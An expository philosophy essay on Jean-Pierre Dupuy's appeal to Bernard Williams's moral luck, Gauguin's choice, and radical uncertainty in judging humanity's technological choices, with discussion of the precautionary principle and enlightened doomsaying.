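# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on moral luck and decisions under radical uncertainty

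## What is moral luck, and what does Williams's Gauguin example show?

Moral luck occurs when the moral judgement of a person or an act depends on things outside that person's control. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has a background in mathematics and logic, made his career at the École Polytechnique in Paris, and has taught for part of each year at Stanford. He says on Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy* that catastrophe has taken up a good portion of his research since 2001. He uses moral luck to answer whether a choice about technology can be right or wrong because of what happens later, even if nobody could have known the outcome when the choice was made. He first gave his answer in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* that Dupuy wrote the book in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. It was published in English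 as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), and its seventh chapter is titled "The Veil of Ignorance and Moral Luck".

The phrase "moral luck" comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory. His main example is a painter, "Gauguin", who leaves his family to paint. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 conference paper, Dupuy says he simplifies the example considerably. Some of what he leaves out affects how far the example can support his conclusions.

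### Control and results

Most people believe, in some form, that blame should follow only what a person controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle, under which people can be morally judged only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors they control. A woman who steps on your foot because someone pushed her does not deserve your anger. The principle also implies that two people who differ only in things neither could control deserve the same moral judgement. Immanuel Kant held a very pure form of this view, believing that a good will would lose none of its worth even if misfortune prevented it from achieving anything.

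Ordinary judgements do not fit the principle. Suppose two people drink too much and drive home, and both cars swerve onto the pavement. One driver hits nobody, while the other kills a pedestrian who happened to be there. They were equally reckless, but the driver who killed someone will face a far more serious charge, and he and others will reproach him far more severely. This is resultant luck, or luck in how an action turns out. The example comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Williams's paper of the same name. Nagel counted three other kinds: circumstantial luck, in the situations a person faces (a man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if he had left Germany in 1930); constitutive luck, in temperament and character; and causal luck, in how earlier events determined what the person wills.

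Nagel did not think dropping the Control Principle would solve the problem of moral luck. Whenever someone points to a new factor outside a person's control, he argued, the principle seems right in that case too, and blaming the person begins to look unfair. But applying the principle consistently would leave almost nothing to praise or blame. He thought the problem had no satisfactory solution.

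Nagel also discussed decisions under uncertainty, which are closer to Dupuy's concerns. His examples include Neville Chamberlain signing the Munich agreement with Hitler and the Decembrists persuading Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825. Nagel accepted that an observer can assess such decisions by what the person could have known, but he held that another assessment has to wait for the outcome, because "how things turn out determines what he has done".

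Later debate has mostly followed Nagel, and Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, warns against assuming that Williams was asking the same question. Nagel's puzzle is why one of two drunken drivers should be more blameworthy than the other, when both are blameworthy. Williams asked whether luck can put a person partly beyond the usual moral assessment.

### The painter's choice

Williams presented his argument in 1976 and revised it in 1981; the website The Information Philosopher carries the revised text. He begins by explaining why Kant's view is attractive. Luck distributes most advantages unequally, so a kind of value that every rational agent can attain offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness". Moral value can offer this solace only if it is both immune to luck and more important than anything else. Williams doubts that people can keep both beliefs. He approaches them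 indirectly, by asking when a person is rationally justified in a decision, and says little about morality until the end.

The historical Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885, as Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* (2010) recounts. Williams borrowed the name but felt free to ignore the facts. He set aside the case of a painter who does not care about his family, since that man's choice is not hard. His Gauguin does care, recognises that leaving will be grim for them, and goes anyway because he believes the other life will enable him really to be a painter. Nobody can foresee whether he will succeed, and his gift is not yet clear enough for him or anyone else to be sure of it.

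Williams considers three moral rules that might justify Gauguin before he leaves, and rejects them all. A rule that allows great creative artists to neglect other claims is useless, because Gauguin cannot yet know whether he is one. A rule for people convinced that they are great artists would reward "obstinacy and fatuous self-delusion". Williams thinks a rule requiring the conviction to be reasonable is even worse, and asks, "Should Gauguin consult professors of art?" A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, has no better answer. He can say afterwards whether it was better or worse that Gauguin went, but that is a judgment about an event and has little bearing on the decision as the painter faced it.

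Williams concludes that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". This justification is retrospective, because it becomes available only once the outcome is known. Gauguin will have a basis for thinking that he was justified in going if he succeeds, but not if he fails. This breaks with a common requirement on rational choice, that a person should be able to apply the justifying considerations when he chooses.

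Later in the essay, Williams explains why the outcome should count for so much by comparing Gauguin's choice with ordinary prudent decisions. Someone who reasons carefully and has bad luck can still stand by his reasoning. Williams suggests that, in practice, this means he sees nothing to change the next time such a choice comes up. But that way of looking back makes sense only if the decision belongs to a run of broadly similar cases. Gauguin will learn something from his decision, but he will not look back on it as one of a series.

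The outcome also changes the person who later judges the decision. If Gauguin succeeds, he looks back from a life that gets much of its significance from that success, and he cannot regret the decision more deeply than he welcomes its result. If he fails, he finds that the project he staked everything on was worthless, and he most deeply regrets the decision to pursue it. Williams is opposing John Rawls, who advised a rational person always to act so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. Williams argues that no one can follow this advice in a case like Gauguin's, because the choice partly shapes the later self who will do the blaming.

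This claim is narrower than saying that success justifies any gamble, or even any high-stakes gamble. It covers only decisions in which a person identifies with a project so closely that its success or failure will determine the standpoint from which he judges it.

### Failing, and having an accident

Suppose that an injury on the way to Tahiti prevents Gauguin from ever painting again. He then has nothing to set against what his family has lost, but the injury doesn't show that he was wrong about himself, and he will never find out whether he was. Williams treats the injury as extrinsic luck, which merely interrupts a project. Intrinsic luck decides whether the project itself succeeds, and here it depends almost entirely on whether Gauguin is a gifted painter. Williams writes that what would prove Gauguin wrong would "not just be that it failed, but that he failed", as he would if he settled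 in Tahiti, worked for years and produced nothing of value.

There are three possible verdicts. Success justifies Gauguin, and it requires both kinds of luck. Lack of talent "unjustifies" him. If the injury stops him, he has no justification, but he also has not discovered that he was wrong to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* adds a converse case that Williams does not discuss, in which an eccentric critic somehow makes Gauguin's mediocre paintings move people. This good extrinsic luck would presumably also leave him neither justified nor unjustified.

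Williams counts Gauguin's talent as luck, even though it belongs to the painter and does not merely happen to him. It is luck relative to his deliberations, because for all Gauguin could tell when he decided, he might have turned out not to have it.

Intrinsic luck can lie partly outside the person who chooses. Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Vronsky. The life she hoped for depends on Vronsky as much as on her, and it breaks down because the relationship is under more strain than it can bear. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended through extrinsic misfortune. Williams would count it as an intrinsic failure if Vronsky had killed himself, even though the act would have been his and not hers. He considers this kind of case, where the decisive luck is partly outside the agent, more typical than Gauguin's.

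### Agent-regret

Williams's discussion of regret is meant to answer an objection that a defender of the Control Principle could raise, that a painter's later feelings are irrelevant because a clear-headed person regrets only what he did voluntarily and badly. Anyone can regret a bad event, but agent-regret is the regret a person feels about what he himself has done, even when he was not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any spectator, including a passenger in the cab. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would also have doubts about a driver who accepted the consolation too readily.

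Agent-regret affects what people do as well as what they feel. The driver may try to make amends, and Williams proposes a test for whether this expresses agent-regret or only a sense of fair compensation. In the test, an insurer pays the victim, and someone else has already paid the premiums. If this would settle the driver's unease, he regards the matter from outside, as a cost that somebody has to bear. He feels the more personal agent-regret if he would still think he ought to do something. Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings towards anyone. People's sense of who they are includes things they did without meaning to, and he did not believe that clearer thinking could remove them.

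The driver wishes without qualification that he had not done what he did, whereas Gauguin wishes he had acted otherwise only if he fails. Gauguin may regret what his family suffered whether he succeeds or fails, since a person can regret the harm an act caused without wishing, all things considered, that he had not done it.

It is harder to say what success gives Gauguin than Williams's confident phrasing suggests. Lang considers six interpretations and finds none satisfactory. On the simplest, the value of the paintings justifies the decision. But the world would lack the paintings whether Gauguin failed through injury or lack of talent, so this reading leaves no basis for the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic luck. It also doesn't fit Anna, who was never going to produce great art. Another reading, which appeals to self-realisation, would justify a bad painter who is happy to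 paint badly all day, with no need of luck. A third group of readings appeals to the absence of regret. But the lorry driver had done nothing unjustified either and still suffers agent-regret, so it is unclear why a successful Gauguin should escape it.

In the reading that Lang considers most refined, success changes Gauguin's point of view. He no longer regrets the decision as a whole, but he can still recall his old point of view and feel the loss it involved. This reading seems the closest to the text, because Williams puts so much weight on the later standpoint. It also fits Williams's careful wording that success gives Gauguin a basis for the thought that he was justified.

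### What success does not settle

Williams says he is concerned mainly with what people like Gauguin and Anna can coherently think about themselves, and only by implication with what others should think of them. He does not define rational justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to depend on whether Gauguin had good reason to believe that leaving would improve his chances of becoming a great painter. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, adopts the same reading and separates this question from that of moral justification. The distinction is useful, but the reading seems too narrow, since a question about Gauguin's evidence would not require Williams to say so much about regret and the standpoint of a later self.

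Nagel questioned from the start whether the example concerns morality. He objected that if success determines only Gauguin's most basic feelings about his decision, those feelings need not be moral ones. Williams partly agreed. He wrote that perhaps such people never acquire a moral justification, and their moral luck lies in how their lives, and the justification they do or do not obtain, relate to morality. But he did not agree that Gauguin had simply stepped outside morality. This Gauguin shares other people's moral concerns and will have only his regrets if he fails, so he runs "a risk within morality". A painter indifferent to his family would not run that risk.

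Even if Gauguin succeeds, his family may have a just complaint. Williams rejects the assumption that nobody can justifiably complain about a justified act, and he gives a counterexample from politics. Citizens can have good reason to approve of a politician's decision while knowing that it cheated or injured particular people. Those people may reject a justification that everyone else accepts, and it would be patronising to tell them that they are too close to see the whole picture. Gauguin's reasons are more personal than a politician's, but his family likewise has no duty to agree with people who love his paintings and have reason to be glad that he left.

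## Why does Dupuy think that probabilities cannot settle such choices?

Dupuy turns to moral luck only after arguing against the usual method for making hard decisions, calculating probabilities. In his book, the chapter on moral luck follows one titled "Precaution, Between Risk and Uncertainty". Childs notes that both belong to a part called "The Limits of Economic Rationality". Dupuy repeated the argument in papers and lectures over the next eight years, often in nearly the same words.

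### How uncertainty became risk

Dupuy's account starts in 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently separated risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the possible outcomes have known or measurable probabilities. For example, an insurer can count how many houses burn down in a year and set a premium. Knight and Keynes used "uncertainty" for situations where the probabilities can't be measured.

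In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage removed the distinction. In his theory a probability expresses the coherence of one person's choices rather than a regularity in nature. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for example, gives rain a probability above one half. A person who doesn't know a probability can then assign probabilities to its possible values and combine them by the ordinary rules.

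Suppose the balls in an urn are either two-thirds black or one-third black, and a person thinks the two mixtures equally likely. For that person, the probability that the next ball is black is (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2. For a single bet, the uncertainty about the urn's contents is thus reduced to ordinary risk, just as if everybody knew that half the balls were black.

In *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*, Dupuy (2003) calls Savage's move a "coup de force". He objects that it treats every uncertainty as epistemic, a lack of knowledge that more research could in principle remove. Uncertainty about the urn is of this kind, because anyone who keeps drawing balls and putting them back will learn which mixture it holds. Dupuy denies that uncertainty about the catastrophes new technologies may bring is too.

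Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, a colleague at the École Polytechnique, also argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2004), a paper on nanotechnology, that people do not choose as Savage's theory requires. They use a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains ten red and ten black balls. Urn B contains twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and then bets on a colour. On Savage's theory, nobody should strictly prefer urn A. Someone who suspects that urn B has more red balls should choose it and bet on red, and someone with no such suspicion should be indifferent. Yet when Ellsberg surveyed a group of leading economists, he found support for his view that people prefer urn A, where they know the odds. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this an aversion to not knowing.

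*Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), a paper on climate change, adds a second experiment. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby told a group that included doctors about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Most answered 95%, but the right answer is about 2%. Most people solved the same problem easily when it was stated in counts. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 others test positive, so about one positive result in 51 is correct. Dupuy and Grinbaum reason that if the mind works with frequencies, it will be of little help with an event that happens only once.

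### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

These findings are about psychology, but Dupuy's main case against Savage concerns the uncertainty itself. He develops it by considering an opponent who says that all uncertainty is epistemic. A falling die obeys deterministic laws, so a being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict how it will land. On this view, the outcome is uncertain for people only because they know too little.

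Dupuy replies that the opponent confuses two limits. One is the limit of what people know at a given time, which could have been different and which research can change. The other is a permanent part of the human condition, since people are finite beings who will never be able to do the infinite calculation. So he counts the uncertainty of the die as "objective", even though it would vanish for an infinite observer.

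Like the throw of a die, new threats are objectively uncertain, but Dupuy says each must be treated as a singular event. There is no long run of similar catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. This leaves radical uncertainty, which further research cannot remove and which, in his view, no probability can express. He calls it "a monster from the standpoint of classic distinctions" because it fits neither of the usual categories, chance and ignorance.

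He offers three reasons for thinking that people really are in this position. One is that ecosystems have tipping points. They can absorb a great deal of damage and remain stable, but beyond a critical threshold they collapse or change abruptly into something else, as water turns to ice. Far from the threshold, a cost-benefit analysis is useless because there seem to be no costs to count, which is how humanity could ignore its effect on the environment for centuries. Near the threshold, the analysis is meaningless because all that matters is not crossing it. Dupuy remarks that an engineer who built a machine whose alarms sounded only when it was too late would lose his job at once. In the 2003 French text, he adds that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

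In their climate paper, Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish tipping points from the better-known unpredictability of chaotic systems, where a tiny error in measuring the starting point can grow into a huge error in the forecast. A tipping point is a property of the set of paths that a system can follow, not a result of measurement error. A very slight change in the system can alter that set drastically, so nobody can rule out a catastrophe in advance without a full description of the complex system.

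Another reason is that technical systems have positive feedback, so small early fluctuations can grow until they fix the direction of the whole system. For example, an early lead for one of two competing designs may attract the users and suppliers who make the lead permanent. The direction is accidental and may be disastrous, but it looks like fate to people inside the system. Dupuy and Grinbaum thought that nanotechnology would make this worse because its engineers would deliberately set off processes they could not control. They traced this ambition to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on machines that reproduce themselves, and they expected future engineers to count it a success when their creations surprised them.

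The last reason is logical. Nobody can predict a state of affairs that depends on future knowledge, because anticipating that knowledge would mean already having it. Dupuy gives the example of a financial bubble bursting. If investors came to expect a crash on a certain date, they would sell immediately, and the crash would come before that date. Publicly predicting the date would therefore make the prediction false, however good the economists' data were.

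Dupuy and Grinbaum add that society is part of the system whose future it tries to predict. In 2005 they gave a range of 1.5 to 6 °C for projected warming by 2100, and attributed half of the uncertainty to not knowing which policies governments would adopt. Those policies depend partly on what people expect, and therefore on the forecasts themselves. They also cite Thomas Breuer's theorem that an observer inside a system can never have full information about the system's state.

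### The precautionary principle

Governments already had a rule for acting when science is unsure, the precautionary principle. Under the French Barnier law of 1995, "the absence of certainties, given the current state of scientific and technological knowledge" is no reason to delay "effective and proportionate preventive measures" against a risk of "grave and irreversible damage to the environment", as long as they come "at an economically acceptable cost". Dupuy cites the Barnier law for this wording in 2003, as he and Grinbaum do in 2004 and in their climate paper, but in his 2005 Stanford lecture he credits the same words to the Maastricht treaty.

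Dupuy finds two ways of thinking in this sentence. Words such as "proportionate" and "acceptable cost" come from economic calculation, while the references to missing certainty and irreversible damage reflect an awareness that the conditions for making decisions have changed. If the damage is truly unknown, nobody can say what measure would be proportionate to it or what adequate prevention would cost.

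In 2000, an official French report by Philippe Kourilsky and Geneviève Viney tried to make the precautionary principle more exact by assigning "known" risks to prevention and "potential" risks to precaution. Dupuy thinks that by "potential" they meant hypothetical, and that they had rediscovered the distinction between risk and uncertainty. But an economist trained on Savage's theory gives a hypothetical risk a subjective probability and then treats it like any other risk. So Dupuy charges that precaution, as people apply it, is usually little more than "a glorified version" of cost-benefit analysis.

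He also argues that the principle covers only epistemic uncertainty. It applies when people lack certainty, so they have to know that they lack it. Under radical uncertainty they may be unaware of what they do not know, much as people do not notice the blind spot in their vision, so they cannot tell whether the principle applies. Dupuy also reads the reference to "the current state" of knowledge as implying that research will close the gap. He objects that learning more sometimes uncovers hidden complexities and leaves the decision-maker less certain.

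Dupuy's main objection is about motive. In *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy (2013) argues that people fail to act because they cannot believe that the worst will happen, even when they know it will, and not because they are uncertain. More research would not help them, because they already know.

Dupuy grew more critical of the principle over time. In the climate paper, he and Grinbaum still credited it with a sound basic intuition, that the new threats need special treatment. By January 2010 he was comparing further criticism of it to shooting at an ambulance. In *Penser les évènements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) says the principle's "original sin" is the belief that a lack of knowledge calls for a new kind of prudence. He thinks the need comes from the enormous stakes, because people can now produce and destroy on a scale whose consequences they cannot imagine.

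The same article adds a justification that does use probabilities. Dupuy says it had not occurred to him when he first developed his position. He writes that floods, cyclones and financial bubbles follow distributions in which extreme events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. In such a "fractal" distribution, the average of all the values above any given value is a constant multiple of that value.

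Dupuy borrows an illustration from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor is crossing water in thick fog and doesn't know whether it is a pond or an ocean. If the expected length of the whole crossing is always 1.3 times the time already travelled, he should expect 3 more days after 10 days and 30 more after 100. He therefore has the strongest reason to think the shore is far away just before he sees it. Dupuy concludes that the better people's reasons for optimism are, the more they should be on their guard. Here he treats extreme events as random and gives them a probability distribution, whereas in the earlier texts he denied that the catastrophes threatening humanity were random.

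### From the urn to Gauguin

In the Stanford lecture, moral luck is the second of Dupuy's three objections to the precautionary principle. Starting with the example of a bet, he argues that the principle's supporters still judge decisions by the standards of probability, and so miss what is distinctive about moral judgement.

An urn contains two-thirds black balls and one-third white ones. A player bets on a colour, draws a ball at random, and puts it back. He should bet on black every time, although he knows that he will lose about one bet in three. If he instead bet on black two-thirds of the time and on white one-third, he would win only (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of his bets. Over 90 draws, he would win about 50 bets, compared with 60 if he always bet on black.

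Suppose that he bets on black and draws a white ball. He has lost, but he was still right to bet on black. Dupuy thinks the same holds for all probabilistic judgement, and that information that arrives after a decision cannot change whether it was rational. He calls this "a limitation of probabilistic judgment" and holds that moral judgement does not share it. In their climate paper, he and Grinbaum extend the point to every current approach to decision-making, including the precautionary principle. Under all of them, a decision is judged only by what the person could have known when acting.

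Dupuy's next example is close to Nagel's drunken driver. A man drives knowing that he has drunk too much, brakes late at a red light and skids past the pedestrian crossing. A child is there in one case but not in the other. Dupuy says that the law, and above all morality, will judge the two cases differently.

Dupuy then supposes that the driver is sober. This man has nothing to reproach himself for when he sets out, but again there either is a child on the crossing or there is not. In Dupuy's view, the outcome still retroactively affects how other people judge the man's conduct and how he judges it himself. Because the sober driver lacks the fault that the two drunken drivers share, only the outcome separates a man whom nobody would think of judging from one who has killed a child.

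Dupuy's last case is Gauguin, "a more complex example". He asks whether the painter is right to leave for Tahiti, and whether leaving is moral. He reports Williams's answer that the choice can only be justified in retrospect, and writes that only success or failure will allow "us–and him" to judge. Like Williams, he treats the painter's ability to fulfil his hopes as partly a matter of luck.

Dupuy's one-paragraph summary leaves out the injury on the voyage, and with it Williams's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic luck. It also does not name agent-regret or mention the family's right to complain even if the paintings are good. Williams was mainly concerned with what the painter could think about himself, while Dupuy lets everyone judge him.

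Dupuy writes of Gauguin, "To say that he is making a bet would be incredibly reductive." A bet is right or wrong when the player places it, so a gambler who loses can still say that he chose well. If Gauguin's departure were a bet, his failure in Tahiti would be like drawing a white ball from the urn, disappointing but irrelevant to whether he should have gone. Dupuy thinks that the concept of moral luck provides the description this choice needs, because it makes what happens later part of the judgement itself.

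### Changes between the versions

The urn example appears in all five texts below, but Dupuy and Grinbaum left the painter out of one joint paper and the drivers out of the other.

| Text | Urn | Drivers | Gauguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy, French article, 2003 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dupuy and Grinbaum, nanotechnology paper, 2004 | yes | yes | no |
| Dupuy, Stanford lecture, 2005 | yes | yes | yes |
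| Dupuy and Grinbaum, climate paper, 2005 | yes | no | yes |
| Dupuy, second French article, 2010 | yes | no | no |

The French article of 2003 already used Gauguin as an example, so Dupuy did not add him later to improve an argument that began with the drivers. In the 2004 paper, the driver serves the same purpose as Gauguin and replaces him in the comparison with humanity that follows.

The last version is the most explicit about when the argument applies. Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, a second article with the same main title as the one from January, introduces moral luck through a list of conditions rather than the drivers or the painter. The consequences of the action must be highly uncertain, the uncertainty must be of a kind that makes calculating probabilities impossible or derisory, and it must be impossible to exclude a catastrophic outcome. Where all this is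 true, he writes, it is "not unreasonable" to accept that the action can only be judged in retrospect, and that the judgement must take account of later events that nobody could have foreseen at the time, even as probabilities.

Dupuy also used the word "derisory" in his 2003 discussion of tipping points, to describe cost-benefit analysis close to a threshold. The condition can therefore cover cases in which someone could produce a figure but it would be irrelevant. Dupuy then uses the urn to show why his position is "scandalous" for any ethics that consists of weighing costs against benefits. He counts the precautionary principle as a sophisticated version of such an ethics.

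In the same passage, Dupuy admits that people have used moral luck to justify the worst atrocities. At the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, the defence lawyer said that his client had committed the kind of crimes that bring the highest decorations to those who win and the gallows to those who lose. Dupuy does not answer the lawyer directly. He says only that one can still reason this way about another case, in which humanity makes the choice.

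## How does he apply moral luck to humanity's technological choices?

Eichmann's lawyer was talking about acts already committed. Dupuy keeps the idea that a verdict can depend on the result, but uses it to guide a choice whose result is still open. Humanity makes that choice, and its descendants may condemn it.

### From one painter to humanity

In the Stanford lecture, Dupuy writes that humanity "taken as a collective subject" is in Gauguin's position on a far larger scale. It has chosen to develop its powers in a certain way, and this choice brings it "under the jurisdiction of moral luck". The path may end in great and irreversible catastrophes, or humanity may find ways to avert, get around or overcome them. Nobody knows which will happen, so nobody can yet say whether the choice was right.

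Gauguin decided at a particular time and knew that he was deciding, but Dupuy names no moment at which humanity chose and no body that chose for it. Nor does he argue in the lecture that humanity can be an agent. He comes closest to doing so in another essay, *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, where he describes humanity as a "quasi-subject" that is only now emerging, as people realise that they are heading for self-destruction and have an absolute responsibility to avoid it. Earlier generations, he says, did not know what they were doing. On this account, the people who began industrial development did not yet belong to a subject that could choose it, so the comparison with Gauguin suits the decision to continue better than the decision to start.

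Dupuy denies that people owe this responsibility to future generations. He doubts that anyone can take a personal interest in anonymous people who do not yet exist. He retells an astronomers' joke about a man who is relieved to hear that the sun will burn up the Earth in six billion years, because he thought the lecturer had said six million. He also thinks that Rawls's theory of justice does not work between generations. It relies on reciprocity, and later generations can give nothing back to earlier ones. It also gives priority to the worst off. If progress makes each generation better off than the last, the first generation is the worst off, and it is also the only one able to help all the others.

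Dupuy argues instead that people owe it to themselves to keep the future open, because the future gives meaning to what they do now. In his second article of 2010, he recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that the meaning of the French Revolution will stay unsettled as long as free people exist. He writes that if humanity destroyed every liveable future, it would make its whole history meaningless. This resembles Williams's point that a successful Gauguin looks back from a life that his success has made significant. Dupuy's claim is much stronger, though, because Gauguin's failure would ruin his own project without changing the meaning of anyone else's past.

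### Anticipating the verdict

Dupuy argues that a verdict can help people who have to choose now, even though it arrives only after the outcome. They cannot anticipate the judgement itself, but they can anticipate "the fact that it must depend on what will be known" later. He concludes that there is still time to ensure that their descendants can never say "too late!", which would mean that those descendants were living where "no human life worthy of the name is possible".

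The player who bets on black can say in advance that he will have chosen well even if he loses. On Dupuy's argument, humanity can't say this about its technologies if its judges will consider the outcome as well as how carefully it weighed the evidence. This doesn't settle which technologies humanity should adopt, because its descendants might also condemn it for giving up one that would have spared them great suffering. To reach his advice, Dupuy needs a further premise, that avoiding irreversible ruin comes before other aims.

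In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the German philosopher Hans Jonas called for an "ethics for the future", which Dupuy describes as any ethics that makes preserving a habitable future an absolute duty. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, Jonas thought that with stakes this high, assigning probabilities to the outcomes is irresponsible, and people must instead look at the worst case and make sure it never happens.

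Jonas's ethics starts from a dilemma. Technology can have such enormous consequences that people have an absolute duty to foresee them before choosing. But the processes they set off are so complex that they cannot foresee the consequences, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Moral luck makes the dilemma worse, because the moral judgement now depends on the outcome as well. Dupuy's argument avoids part of the dilemma, since a person can know without a forecast that the judgement will depend on the outcome.

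Dupuy is less settled about which moral theory this requires. In 2004 he and Grinbaum held that no existing theory was adequate. They included consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, because it handles uncertainty by assigning probabilities. In the lecture a year later, Dupuy says that high stakes leave people no choice but consequentialism. The two positions are consistent only if he means a form of consequentialism that does not use expected values, and he does not say how it would rank uncertain outcomes.

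The phrase "veil of ignorance", which Dupuy uses for people's inability to see the outcome, comes from Rawls. Rawls asked his readers to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, so that none of them could favour themselves. This imagined ignorance is a device for reaching a fair agreement, and readers can drop it at any time. Dupuy uses the phrase for everyone's real ignorance of the future, which only time will end. By 2010 he was writing of "the veil of the future", which no longer echoes Rawls and is clearer.

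In the same 2010 article, Dupuy quotes Jonas on the "anticipatory remorse" that people can feel about what will happen long after them. Jonas and Dupuy want people to feel something like the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver, but before the harm occurs, while it can still change what they do. This is close to the advice Williams rejected, that a rational person should act so that he need never blame himself. Dupuy asks for less than Rawls did, since he wants to rule out one kind of outcome and not every regret. But he still assumes that people can know now what their descendants would find unforgivable. That is plausible for the end of any decent human life, but much less so for smaller disasters.

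### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy says that anticipating this retrospective judgement "founds and justifies" enlightened doomsaying, the policy of treating a future catastrophe as real so that people act to avoid it. He admits that he chose the name because he likes to provoke.

The policy is his answer to people's inability to believe in catastrophes they know are coming. His example in the lecture is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, Bergson was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy blames a common view of time, in which people believe they are free to act otherwise and infer that the future is not yet real. On this view, a statement such as "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false, and the future contains nothing to fear. Dupuy calls the inference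 a fallacy but leaves the proof to his other work.

Dupuy illustrates the remedy with a parable by Günther Anders, a German philosopher and friend of Jonas. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that they are the dead, and that the catastrophe happened "tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false". If the ark works, people may laugh at Noah for being wrong. Jonas thought this would be very unjust, because a warning may prove false only because people listened to it.

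### Projected time and the weight ε

A warning is easy to understand in the ordinary picture of time, which Dupuy calls occurring time, because the future has many branches and the warning describes one that people can still avoid. The French traffic service Bison Futé forecasts jams on the busiest days to persuade drivers to stay at home. If they do, the jam remains something that could have happened. Dupuy thinks this picture cannot make anyone believe the worst will happen, because it treats the catastrophe as one possibility among many.

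Projected time has no branches. The future is fixed, and any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible. People's expectations of the future affect what they do, and what they do produces the future. A forecast has to be a fixed point of this loop, meaning that people's reactions to the forecast bring about the future it described.

Dupuy takes French economic planning under Pierre Massé as his model. The economist Roger Guesnerie wrote that the planners sought an image of the future that was desirable, and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real. For example, if firms believe the economy will grow, they invest, and their investment makes it grow.

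A catastrophe is harder to fit into the loop, because if people believe the forecast and prevent the disaster, the forecast was false. Dupuy compares this to the story of a judge who kills people destined to commit crimes, so that the crimes never happen. He calls it the Jonah paradox, after the biblical prophet who had to announce a city's destruction. Jonah's name in French is Jonas, which is also the surname of the philosopher Hans Jonas.

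There seem to be only two fixed futures, and neither works:

- If the future simply contains the catastrophe, people who foresee it will act to prevent it, and it will not happen.
- If the future does not contain it at all, then in projected time it is impossible. People have nothing to fear and no reason to act.

Dupuy's solution is to keep the catastrophe in the future with a very small weight, ε. He rewrites Guesnerie's formula so that people seek an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". Deterrence then fails with probability ε and works with probability 1 − ε. This would be trivial arithmetic in occurring time, but Dupuy claims that in projected time deterrence works *because* it fails with probability ε, since this weight keeps the catastrophe real enough to frighten people.

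This is why the scheme fails at ε = 0. When ε is one in a thousand, deterrence works with a probability of 0.999, and that probability approaches 1 as ε shrinks. But it doesn't reach 1 when ε is exactly zero, because the catastrophe is then no longer part of the future, and the fear that deterrence depends on disappears with it.

Dupuy insists that the accident is already written into the future, "rather like a slip of the pen", and is not a branch that events might take. He compares the fixed point to a quantum system in two states at once, one with the catastrophe and one without. He offers this only as a sketch, and it is the hardest part of his position to assess. He does not explain what determines the size of ε or why quantum superposition should apply to human history. His texts also differ on what ε is. Dupuy and Grinbaum say this weight is not the objective probability of the catastrophe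 and is unrelated to how often it occurs, but Dupuy calls ε a probability in the 2005 lecture. The earlier description fits better with his view that no probability can express such threats.

Moral luck does not depend on any of this. Someone who believes in ordinary branching time can accept that descendants will judge by results, and can act on that. Dupuy needs the loop only because he thinks people cannot otherwise believe in the catastrophe. He and Grinbaum weaken that claim in their 2004 paper, where they concede that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust.

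### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a good test of the argument because some of its engineers would welcome being surprised by their own creations. Dupuy and Grinbaum see in this ambition a change that Hannah Arendt described in 1958. She wrote that scientists had once observed nature but were now starting new natural processes whose outcome nobody could predict or reverse.

Gauguin accepts uncertainty about his talent because he has no other way to become a painter, whereas the engineers in this account want uncertainty for its own sake. They could therefore succeed by their own standard and still cause a disaster, which makes it harder to say whose success would justify the choice. Dupuy and Grinbaum were describing what engineers hoped to do more than what the industry was doing. They acknowledged that most nanotechnology in 2004 concerned new materials, whose main danger was toxicity,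 and that self-replicating machines might never exist. But they argued that the ambition could still have effects because it drives research.

They propose "ongoing normative assessment", which they call a practice rather than a principle and intend for everyone from a single scientist to the informed public. Through research and public debate, people should keep forming an image of the future that is attractive and credible enough to make them bring it about, and an image of a catastrophe that is repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it.

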